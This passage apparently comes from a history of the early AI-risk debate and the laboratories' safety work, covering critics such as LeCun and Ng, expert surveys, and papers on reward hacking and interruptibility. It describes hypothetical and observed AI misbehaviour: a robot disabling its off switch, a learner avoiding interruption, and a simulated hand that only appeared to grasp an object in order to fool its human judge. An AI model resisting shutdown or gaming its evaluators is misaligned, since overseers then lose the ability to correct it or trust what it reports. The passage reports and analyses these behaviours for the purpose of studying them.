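These dismissals were useful to OpenAI. In April 2016, a New York Times reporter asked Musk to respond to Zuckerberg. Musk wrote that it was wise to be cautious and to keep any one company or person from controlling AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." His reply is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

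### Could an ordinary mistake be enough?

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who was by then an analyst at GiveWell, answered LeCun's post point by point. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away, and said that he and Nick Bostrom had always said so. He mainly objected that LeCun had argued against malevolent AI, which nobody he knew of was worried about. He quoted Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, to explain the real concern.

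Russell's argument is partly mathematical. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective places no limit on them. A program that runs a factory, for example, might control output, costs and the amount of waste that goes into a river. If its designer includes only output and costs in the objective, the program will dump waste whenever that saves money, regardless of the harm to fish.

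If Russell is right, one important omission in a capable system's objective might be enough to cause a disaster, and competent engineers leave things out all the time. Metz describes how OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. It scored them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

That example also helps LeCun's case, because the fault was obvious and harmless. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, he compared making AI reliable to learning to build aircraft that don't crash, which engineers managed over time. The interviewer asked him about a trading program that maximises its returns by buying up food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has many checks and balances, and that most companies simply maximise profits while laws keep the economy from going haywire. This is a good answer for any system weaker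 than the police and the courts, but it is less reassuring about one that could outwit them, which was the kind Russell had in mind.

LeCun also argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. Russell answered this argument in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016). He wrote that a robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

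The two men were still arguing about the coffee robot three years later. According to The Next Web (2019), LeCun replied that the robot would lose its reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives. His first point limits the danger to the time before delivery, which might be long enough for the robot to do harm. His second point is more important. It assumes that everyone able to build such a machine will know which objectives are dangerous and avoid them, even when a rival is close behind.

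Russell thought engineers could remove a robot's reason to resist being switched off by making it uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot believes that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing 10 points. If it goes ahead regardless, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it lets the owner switch it off, and the owner does so only when the plan is bad, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, so it does better by letting the owner stop it. This works only if the owner can recognise a bad plan, and Russell acknowledged that people are often irrational and disagree with one another.

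LeCun and Russell both thought that engineers could make advanced AI safe. LeCun expected them to do it as part of making their products work, while Russell thought that the field's standard method of giving a machine a fixed objective was the problem.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng of Baidu argued mainly that the danger was far off. In an early 2015 interview, published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might have to deal with evil AI in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now.

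Ng cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was distant. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the text available in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new algorithms. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that nearly all of deep learning's economic value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that the supply of such examples was limited.

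AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol in March 2016 did not change his mind, and he repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco the next day. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying he had no objection to a committee on killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it".

He also thought the fear did harm. He believed it was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports his complaint that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious problem of lost jobs.

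Russell replied in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Two people who worried about AI had made the same point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades.

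Russell also thought the Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

He also liked to recall that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. There must be many forgotten cases in which a sceptic was right, so this one shows only that an expert's confidence is weak evidence about when a breakthrough will come. Progress since 2015 has been much faster than Ng's talk of hundreds of years suggested.

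None of this answers Ng's better point, that he could not see what to do. If nobody knows how to make progress on a problem, starting early wastes time. The best reply was to produce research problems, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did so in June 2016, describing faults that researchers could study in existing machines. This made Ng's position, which was quite reasonable in early 2015, harder to defend eighteen months later.

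### Etzioni's survey, and what researchers thought

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed the January 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI but became one of the most persistent critics of Bostrom and Musk. He accused Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking of the same fear of the unknown that had made weavers attack mechanical looms. He also complained that people who made gloomy predictions ignored how AI could help prevent medical errors and car accidents. Russell thought this last complaint was absurd, because an engineer can study nuclear meltdowns without opposing electricity.

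In September 2016 Etzioni argued in MIT Technology Review that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. He had arranged for the AAAI, the main American AI society, to ask 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

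Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but he drew a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell, who was worried about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They suggested that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That headline would also have been misleading, because the fellows apparently had no way to answer "perhaps". Etzioni replied that scientists should judge the risk from data, and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

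Two other surveys did ask about danger. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report answers collected in 2012 and 2013 from 170 people in four groups. One group had attended conferences on AGI, and another consisted of 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 answered in May and June 2016. Both surveys asked people to assume that machines would one day match or beat human workers, and to give the probability of each long-run outcome for humanity:

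| Outcome | AGI conference-goers, 2012–13 (mean) | Most-cited AI authors, 2012–13 (mean) | Machine-learning researchers, 2016 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Neutral | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 24% | 8% | 5% |

People who chose to attend a conference on AGI were three times as worried about catastrophe as the most-cited authors. Toby Walsh was therefore right to complain, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts. But even the most-cited authors put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, which is high compared with LeCun's view that it would take a series of absurd mistakes.

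The 2016 survey is the best guide to what ordinary researchers thought. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents an extract from Russell's argument, the one Muehlhauser had quoted to LeCun. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. On safety research in general, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and 12% wanted less.

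As late as March 2018, Etzioni told a conference that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Surveys indicate that more than a few of them took the problem seriously, but he was roughly right if he meant that few thought it urgent. A laboratory could therefore ignore the subject without seeming strange to the people it wanted to hire.

These numbers are rough. Only 21% of the researchers answered, and those who did not had more citations on average. The answers about dates depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave even odds that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but others who were asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, gave a figure of 122 years. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the first milestone in 30 years, compared with 74 years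 for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected to a later survey in the series because asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to think of AI as a threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 2016 questionnaire also gave extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

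### Microsoft, IBM and Google Brain

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought the danger was probably small but somebody should study it. As president of the AAAI, he had set up a panel on AI's long-term future, which held its last meeting at Asilomar in February 2009. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study, with a new report every five years, and he and his wife helped pay for it.

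*Reflections and Framing*, the founding memo by Horvitz (2014), lists 18 topics, including privacy, law, jobs, weapons and crime. One is the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz wanted research on how this might happen and how to prevent it, and thought it could calm people's fears by either showing that the danger was not real or finding ways to reduce it. But he expected the harm from delays in using AI to remain the larger problem, since hospitals were slow to adopt methods that could already save lives.

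In January 2015 he said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. A few days later Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, contradicted him on Reddit. Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, then to become intelligent enough to cause concern a few decades later, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He did not understand why some people were not worried. Gates no longer ran Microsoft, so his opinion did not commit the company.

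In 2016 the hundred-year study published its first report, on how AI might affect city life by 2030. GeekWire's summary was that readers should put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least 15 years and prepare for changes in their jobs. The report also stated, in one sentence, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell objected that its authors, who included Etzioni, gave no argument for this. He found it odd that AI researchers would defend their field by predicting that it would never reach its goal.

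The hospitals and businesses that bought IBM's Watson needed to know whether they could rely on its advice. IBM therefore talked about trust and machines that would assist professionals rather than replace them. In January 2017 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, published principles for AI that began with the aim of augmenting human intelligence. The principles addressed customers' concerns about reliability and workers' fears for their jobs, but had little to do with controlling a system more capable than its users.

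Google Brain's leaders said little in public about AGI. Fortune (2016) reported that Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, had dismissed people's fears about AI. But researchers at Brain helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the leaders' silence does not mean that their staff were unconcerned about safety.

### What they offered instead

Facebook pointed to its products and its openness. LeCun's usual examples were safer cars, better medical scans and software that describes photographs aloud to blind users. According to a photo caption in *5 Things We Learned From This Mark Zuckerberg Interview* (Kokalitcheva, 2016), the company began donating servers to research institutes across Europe in February 2016, starting in Germany. LeCun also warned that rapid technological change tends to concentrate wealth, and criticised politicians for refusing to discuss how to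 share it.

Ng took job losses more seriously than most of his peers. He thought the people who created AI had a duty to help those it put out of work, and he suggested a basic income or, since America might not be ready for that, paying people to study. He was also chairman of Coursera, which sells online courses and would have benefited from the second proposal.

Facebook also had a commercial reason to play down the danger, since it was putting AI into nearly everything it made and frightened voters might demand regulation. DeepMind and OpenAI had a commercial reason to talk about danger, because it helped them recruit. Facebook had less need of a moral argument because it could offer high pay and freedom to publish. Self-interest could explain either position, so it does not show who was right. LeCun also expected no laboratory to get far ahead of the rest, so he had little reason to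 present his own as the most responsible.

Laboratories that set aside distant dangers still had to deal with present ones, and Facebook did this badly. In April 2018 Zuckerberg spent two days answering questions in Congress about users' privacy and the spread of misinformation before the 2016 election. Horvitz had asked in his 2014 memo what would happen to democracy when people could train systems to covertly change voters' minds. Concentrating on near-term problems had not made Facebook quick to notice them, though most of the blame belongs to the company's managers rather than LeCun's researchers.

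Russell thinks the problem he was worried about had already occurred on social media. He argues that companies designed their algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by changing what people wanted, with disastrous results for democracy. The extent of the damage is disputed. But if Russell is even partly right, Facebook's industry had made the kind of mistake that LeCun thought only very stupid engineers would make.

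LeCun has not changed his mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses him as its example of an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. Zuckerberg's position has changed more. In July 2025 he announced that Meta would pursue "personal superintelligence" and acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns. Russell still warns that AI could be the last event in human history.

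## How much safety work did the laboratories do?

At the end of 2016, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together probably had fewer than ten full-time researchers working on the risks of advanced AI. These researchers and their outside partners wrote several influential papers, and companies now use a later version of one of their methods to train chatbots. The AI failures that made the news in those years were of a different kind. They involved a photo album, a chatbot and a hospital app, and more careful testing or more respect for patients would probably have prevented them.

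### Three early papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the June 2016 paper about accidents, came mainly from Google Brain, where Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked. Their co-authors were John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. The paper was a research agenda, so it reviewed earlier work and suggested experiments but did not report any new ones.

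Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, which can lead to harmful side effects or to "reward hacking", where the system gets the reward without doing the job. The objective may also be right but impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object. Even with the right objective, a system may do something dangerous while it is learning, or fail in conditions that its training did not cover.

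Harmful side effects are harder to prevent than they seem. Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. The designer can penalise it for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else it might damage. The designer could instead penalise any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. A better rule might penalise differences from how the room would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is already holding a heavy box.

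A third idea is to limit the robot's influence, measured roughly by how precisely its actions control what happens next. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two settings, so it would count as only one bit of influence. A robot might also smash the vase early so that it can't break it later, which would reduce its influence.

The agenda defined an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not intend, so it barely covered designers who wanted the wrong thing or never consulted the people affected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects of each that the original framework did not adequately address.

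DeepMind's best-known safety paper of 2016, *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Orseau and Armstrong, was about the off switch. Russell's coffee robot disables its switch because it can work out what being switched off would mean, but a robot that learns by trial and error could pick up a similar habit without that reasoning. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore averages about 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to go out. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

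Their solution is to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. How easy this is depends on the learning method. Two standard methods both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, and update it after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next action)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The method called Q-learning treats the best available action as the "next action", whether or not the robot takes it, while the method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes. So if an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa counts the stop against whatever the robot did just before, and Q-learning ignores it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions do not distort what Q-learning eventually learns, and that a simple change makes the same true of Sarsa. They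 also proved that designers could make even an ideal learner interruptible, though no real computer could run one.

These proofs need strong assumptions. The operator must already have given the robot the right goal. In the Q-learning proof, the robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other. That rules out permanent mistakes, though preventing them is the best reason to have an off switch. The robot also needs enough practice to learn the task, so the button has to fail some of the time at first and become reliable only later. Assumptions like these are normal in a first theoretical result, but much more work would be needed before anyone could rely on it.

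The press was much more excited, and newspapers wrote about Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. The paper was actually about what a robot learns from having such a button pressed. MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic". Oxford's announcement, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, presented the work as a joint effort by the university and the company. One of the paper's two authors worked at DeepMind, so the company got a lot of credit for safety from a small contribution.

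The third paper, from June 2017, has had the most practical effect. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs for tasks whose goal nobody can write down. It is hard to give a formula for a good backflip, but most people know one when they see it. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The program tries things out in a video game or a simulated world.
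2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network learns to predict these choices by scoring the behaviour, and the program practises to get a higher score.

The second network adds up the scores over each clip. If the totals are *A* and *B*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with this probability:

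e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*)

For totals of 2 and 1, that gives 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. To account for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

The method needed little human effort. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. Non-expert contractors compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Most of the standard tasks took between 15 minutes and 5 hours of their time, and teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour. On some tasks the program did better than one trained on the true score, possibly because people's choices gave it more useful guidance along the way.

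The person judging the system still has to tell good behaviour from bad. In one early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This problem becomes more serious as AI systems take on work that people cannot easily check.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had authors from both laboratories, including Christiano and Amodei, who were at OpenAI by then, and three people from DeepMind, one of them its co-founder Shane Legg. It came out in the same year that OpenAI's founders told each other they feared Demis Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. The researchers evidently trusted each other more than their leaders did, and their collaboration is some of the best evidence that both laboratories' interest in safety was sincere.

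It is harder to decide how much of this work counts as safety. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and other companies followed. A system that does what people want is both safer and easier to sell, so a laboratory that cared only about profit would eventually have had good reason to do the same research. The interruptibility paper had far less practical effect, but it is in one way better evidence of motive because it had no obvious commercial use.

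### How many people, and how much money?

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* has the most detailed estimates from the time. At the end of 2016 the largest technical group was at MIRI, which had seven research fellows. DeepMind's was probably second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just joined. Farquhar's figure for OpenAI and Google Brain was between 0.5 and 1.5. He based these numbers on hearsay about hiring, and Google had not confirmed its own.

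With numbers this small, one person changing jobs made a visible difference. Amodei was one of the two lead authors on *Concrete Problems* while at Google Brain, and he had moved to OpenAI by January 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017). His move may have removed much of Google Brain's safety effort and doubled OpenAI's.

Farquhar also estimated what organisations spent. He counted only work by people who were explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. In millions of dollars, rounded, his figures were:

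| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Strategy, ethics, outreach and training | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

He discussed OpenAI alongside the companies, although it was legally a non-profit. Most of the university money came from grants funded by Musk's donation.

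Spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, but Farquhar warned that this overstated the growth in research because companies paid so much. A researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit post for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much while doing the same work. Several people moved from the institutes to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, which raised total spending without adding anyone to the field.

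The effect of pay is probably smaller for MIRI, because its $1.75 million budget, including all other costs, comes to $250,000 per research fellow. Farquhar's assumed cost for a company researcher was not much more, at $300,000 including overheads and computing, and was low compared with the offers Greg Brockman was hearing about in 2016.

The company figure for 2016 also looks high on Farquhar's own assumptions. At $300,000 per person, $1.6 million would pay for more than five people for a full year, but most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016 and cannot have done much of the work. The discrepancy does not matter much because the estimates are rough, and they are too rough to rank the laboratories by.

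The estimates are good enough to show how little companies spent on safety research. In 2016, OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than Farquhar estimated all companies together spent on it. DeepMind spent £200 million (about $260 million) on staff in 2017, according to Hodson. The forecast for safety research at all companies that year was less than 1% of that amount.

In the laboratories' defence, a large budget might have achieved little in 2015, because very few people had the skills for this research and nobody knew which problems were worth working on. Farquhar's definition also left out research that people did for other reasons on verifying, securing or controlling software, some of which would help with advanced AI. Wider definitions give larger totals, but safety remains a small part of the field. ETO Research Almanac's *AI safety* counts about 31,000 articles on the subject between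 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all articles on AI.

The shortage of people explains the small number of safety researchers in 2015 better than it explains the number at the end of 2016. By then *Concrete Problems* had described problems that any good machine-learning researcher could start on, and DeepMind employed several hundred people. Three or four safety researchers is very few for a laboratory co-founded by Legg, who had called AI the greatest risk of the century.

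### Which AGI projects worked on safety?

DeepMind and OpenAI still did more safety work than most groups trying to build AGI. In 2017 Seth Baum tried to find every AGI project in the world and record what each was doing about safety. He searched the web, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and 11 earlier technical surveys. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published his survey, which lists 45 projects.

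Baum put each project in one of four categories based on what it had published. A project was "active" if it had a dedicated effort on AGI safety, and "moderate" if it acknowledged the problem without working on it. A "dismissive" project argued that the worry was mistaken. He labelled the rest "unspecified" because he could not find enough to judge. He also sorted projects by their stated goals. A "humanitarian" project wanted to benefit humanity, and an "intellectualist" one wanted knowledge or the achievement of building an AGI.

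Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise three years later. They made small changes to the rules and applied them to the original 45 projects as well. By also searching a database of start-ups and a website where programmers share code, they found many projects that Baum had missed, which brought the number active in 2017 to 70:

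| | Baum's 45 projects, recoded | All 70 known to be active in 2017 | 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |

Some projects had more than one stated goal and others had none, so the last two rows do not add up to the number of projects.

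Fewer than a third of the original projects were active on safety, and the later search lowered the share to 23%. The share barely changed over the next three years, reaching 25% in 2020. Most projects did not mention the danger, and very few openly dismissed it. This suggests Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were unusual in arguing about the subject at all.

These counts treat a hobbyist and DeepMind as one project each. At least 25 of Baum's 45 projects had about 15 full-time staff or fewer, while DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest. Counting researchers instead would therefore show a larger share working for organisations that took safety seriously, but it would also show how few people there worked on it. The survey left out groups that did deep learning without saying they wanted to build AGI. In 2020 this excluded Google Brain, although its researchers had written much of *Concrete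 Problems*.

Baum found that companies were more likely than universities to be active on safety. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's abstract, the stated goal of academic projects tended to be advancing knowledge, while that of company projects tended to be benefiting humanity. A professor who thinks of AGI as a scientific puzzle may not ask what would happen if somebody solved it. Many of the academic programs were also so far from general intelligence that their makers had little reason to worry about losing control of them.

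The gap looks much smaller in the 2020 figures. Of the 42 projects based only in companies, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 based only in universities (38%). If one more university project had mentioned safety, the two shares would have been almost equal. A project's stated goal made more difference. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 (55%) were active or moderate, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectualist goals (36%).

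Baum's findings depend on what the projects chose to publish. Companies have press offices, recruits to impress and perhaps regulators to reassure, so they have more reason than university groups to publish a page about safety. Some of the difference Baum found between the two may therefore reflect publicity. To count as "active" on safety, a project needed a dedicated effort and not just a mention of the subject, but the effort did not have to be large or effective.

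The answers about goals show how far public statements can be from the truth. In 2020, 45 projects belonged to for-profit companies, but making money was a stated goal of only three projects in the whole survey. A few companies explicitly denied that it was a goal, and some others may have put humanity first. But Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that the true number of profit-seeking projects was probably larger, which seems very likely. The survey is a good guide to how these organisations presented themselves, but a much weaker guide to their motives.

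### Mistakes that reached the public

Anyone who used the companies' products could see how carefully the companies handled their existing AI. Three cases from 2015 to 2017 became well known, and only one involved a laboratory that had made safety part of its public image.

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". The app used neural networks to sort people's photographs. Google apologised quickly and stopped the app from using the label. When Wired magazine tested the app in January 2018, it still did not label anything as a gorilla, a chimpanzee or a monkey, even when shown one.

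The mistake probably had more than one cause. A network learns little about people who rarely appear in its training photographs. The usual way of training a network to recognise pictures also treats all wrong answers alike, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a person with an ape. An average error rate hides the difference too. Somebody has to decide in advance which mistakes are intolerable and test for them, and a modest test on photographs of Black people might well have caught this one. Removing the label was a sensible emergency fix for a photo album, but it did not make the network better at telling people from animals.

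A year later, Amodei and colleagues included "poorly curated training data" in their list of causes. They illustrated all the causes with an imaginary robot, although their employer had recently provided a real example of this one. They left fairness to other researchers, which was a reasonable way to divide a large subject, but it meant that a laboratory could have excellent researchers working on "safety" while its parent company released products without properly checking whether they would insult people.

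Microsoft had the next public failure. On 23 March 2016, a week after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, the company released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users set out to corrupt it, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they wrote. It soon began posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

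Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised two days later. He wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay with many kinds of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. Microsoft's confidence was understandable, because its existing chatbot in China was popular and had not had the same trouble. But a program that learns from strangers will also learn from those who are malicious. Two of Microsoft's research leaders had signed the January 2015 open letter, and the agenda attached to it listed protection against manipulation by outsiders as a main area of research.

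Tay's case shows why control after release matters. Microsoft could withdraw the program as soon as it misbehaved, so the harm was mostly to the people it insulted and to Microsoft's reputation. The same mistake would have been much more serious in a system that people depended on or that its owner could not recall.

DeepMind's failure concerned medical records. In September 2015 it made an agreement with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, and received identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to develop and test an app called Streams. The app warned doctors and nurses about patients who might have acute kidney injury. It used a formula that the health service already used, so the case did not involve machine learning. The records covered far more people than those with kidney trouble, and most of the patients did not know that a company owned by Google had their records.

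New Scientist revealed the extent of the agreement in April 2016. In July 2017 the British information commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data-protection law. The hospital had not told patients enough, and it had not shown that the test required so many records. A person who had gone to the emergency department years earlier would not expect the hospital to give their records to a company for testing an app. The commissioner required the hospital to change its practices but did not fine it.

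The ruling was against the hospital because the hospital was legally responsible for the data and DeepMind processed it on the hospital's behalf. According to the ruling, DeepMind therefore did not break the law, but it had helped to design the project and had accepted the records. It later admitted, with unusual frankness, that it had underestimated how complicated the health service and its rules were, and had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about patients. DeepMind wanted to be trusted with AGI, but it had made this mistake in an area where rules, regulators and centuries of medical ethics could already guide it.

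Mustafa Suleyman, who led DeepMind's health division, set up an outside panel of well-known people from British health care and technology to review its work. The agreement with the Royal Free was older than the division, so the panel could not have stopped it. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for members to have the powers of non-executive directors, who can hold a company's managers to account. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this.

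Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it by arguing that its members had something more radical than a director's powers, because they had no duty of confidentiality and could say whatever they liked in public. This was an advantage over DeepMind's secret safety board. But publicity works best when a company is still deciding what to do and cares what people think, whereas a director with a vote can sometimes stop a decision even when the company is willing to be criticised for it.

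The health team's move to Google in 2018 was such a decision. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patients' data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had moved yet, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not let Google use the data in its other products. These are significant protections, and there is no evidence that Google broke them. But Streams would now be a Google product, which is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's promise to patients. The panel had no power to prevent the move, and Google later disbanded it.

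## What can the surviving record prove about the founders' intentions?

The record on OpenAI is much fuller than the record on DeepMind because Musk's lawsuit made a large part of OpenAI's early correspondence public. Google was not a party to the case, so DeepMind's internal emails from the same years have mostly stayed private, and what outsiders know about its founders' motives comes largely from Hodson's unnamed sources and Mallaby's interviews. If OpenAI's founders look more calculating than DeepMind's, this difference in disclosure may be part of the reason.

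### What each kind of source is good for

| Kind of source | Example | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements of the time | OpenAI's launch post | What the founders wanted people to believe | They wrote it to persuade |
| Private emails | Altman's plan of June 2015 | Who told whom what, and when | The writer often wants something from the reader |
| Legal documents | OpenAI's bylaws | What somebody could enforce | Lawyers may have copied a standard form |
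| Sworn testimony | Musk on his quarrel with Larry Page | An account that the other side could challenge | He gave it a decade later, with billions at stake |
| Anonymous reporting | Hodson on DeepMind's agreement with Google | Facts that nobody would confirm openly | Readers cannot judge the source's motives |
| Biography with the subject's help | Mallaby on Hassabis | The subject's own view, in detail | It relies on memory and on continued access |

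Private emails are the most useful part of the record, but they are easy to over-interpret. Altman's 2015 emails about safety went to Elon Musk, who had publicly called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and whose money Altman wanted. Altman may have meant everything he wrote, but he had reason to write it even if he didn't.

Many decisions also left no email. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first two members of a "Safety Board". The board would hold the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and they might add three more members over the following year. Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." A month later Altman proposed a bylaw with much the same purpose, but the bylaws that took effect in January 2016 had no such rule.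 The October email shows that the idea was more than a passing thought. But the founders may well have dropped it in a conversation that nobody wrote down, so their silence about it in the emails proves very little.

### How the emails came out

OpenAI published the first batch of emails in March 2024, soon after Musk first sued, and chose ones that supported its defence against the charge that it had betrayed its mission. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to these emails, Musk had accepted that OpenAI would not always share its science. OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email about becoming less open as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Musk's court filings made more emails public later that year, and OpenAI replied in December with a second post and its own timeline.

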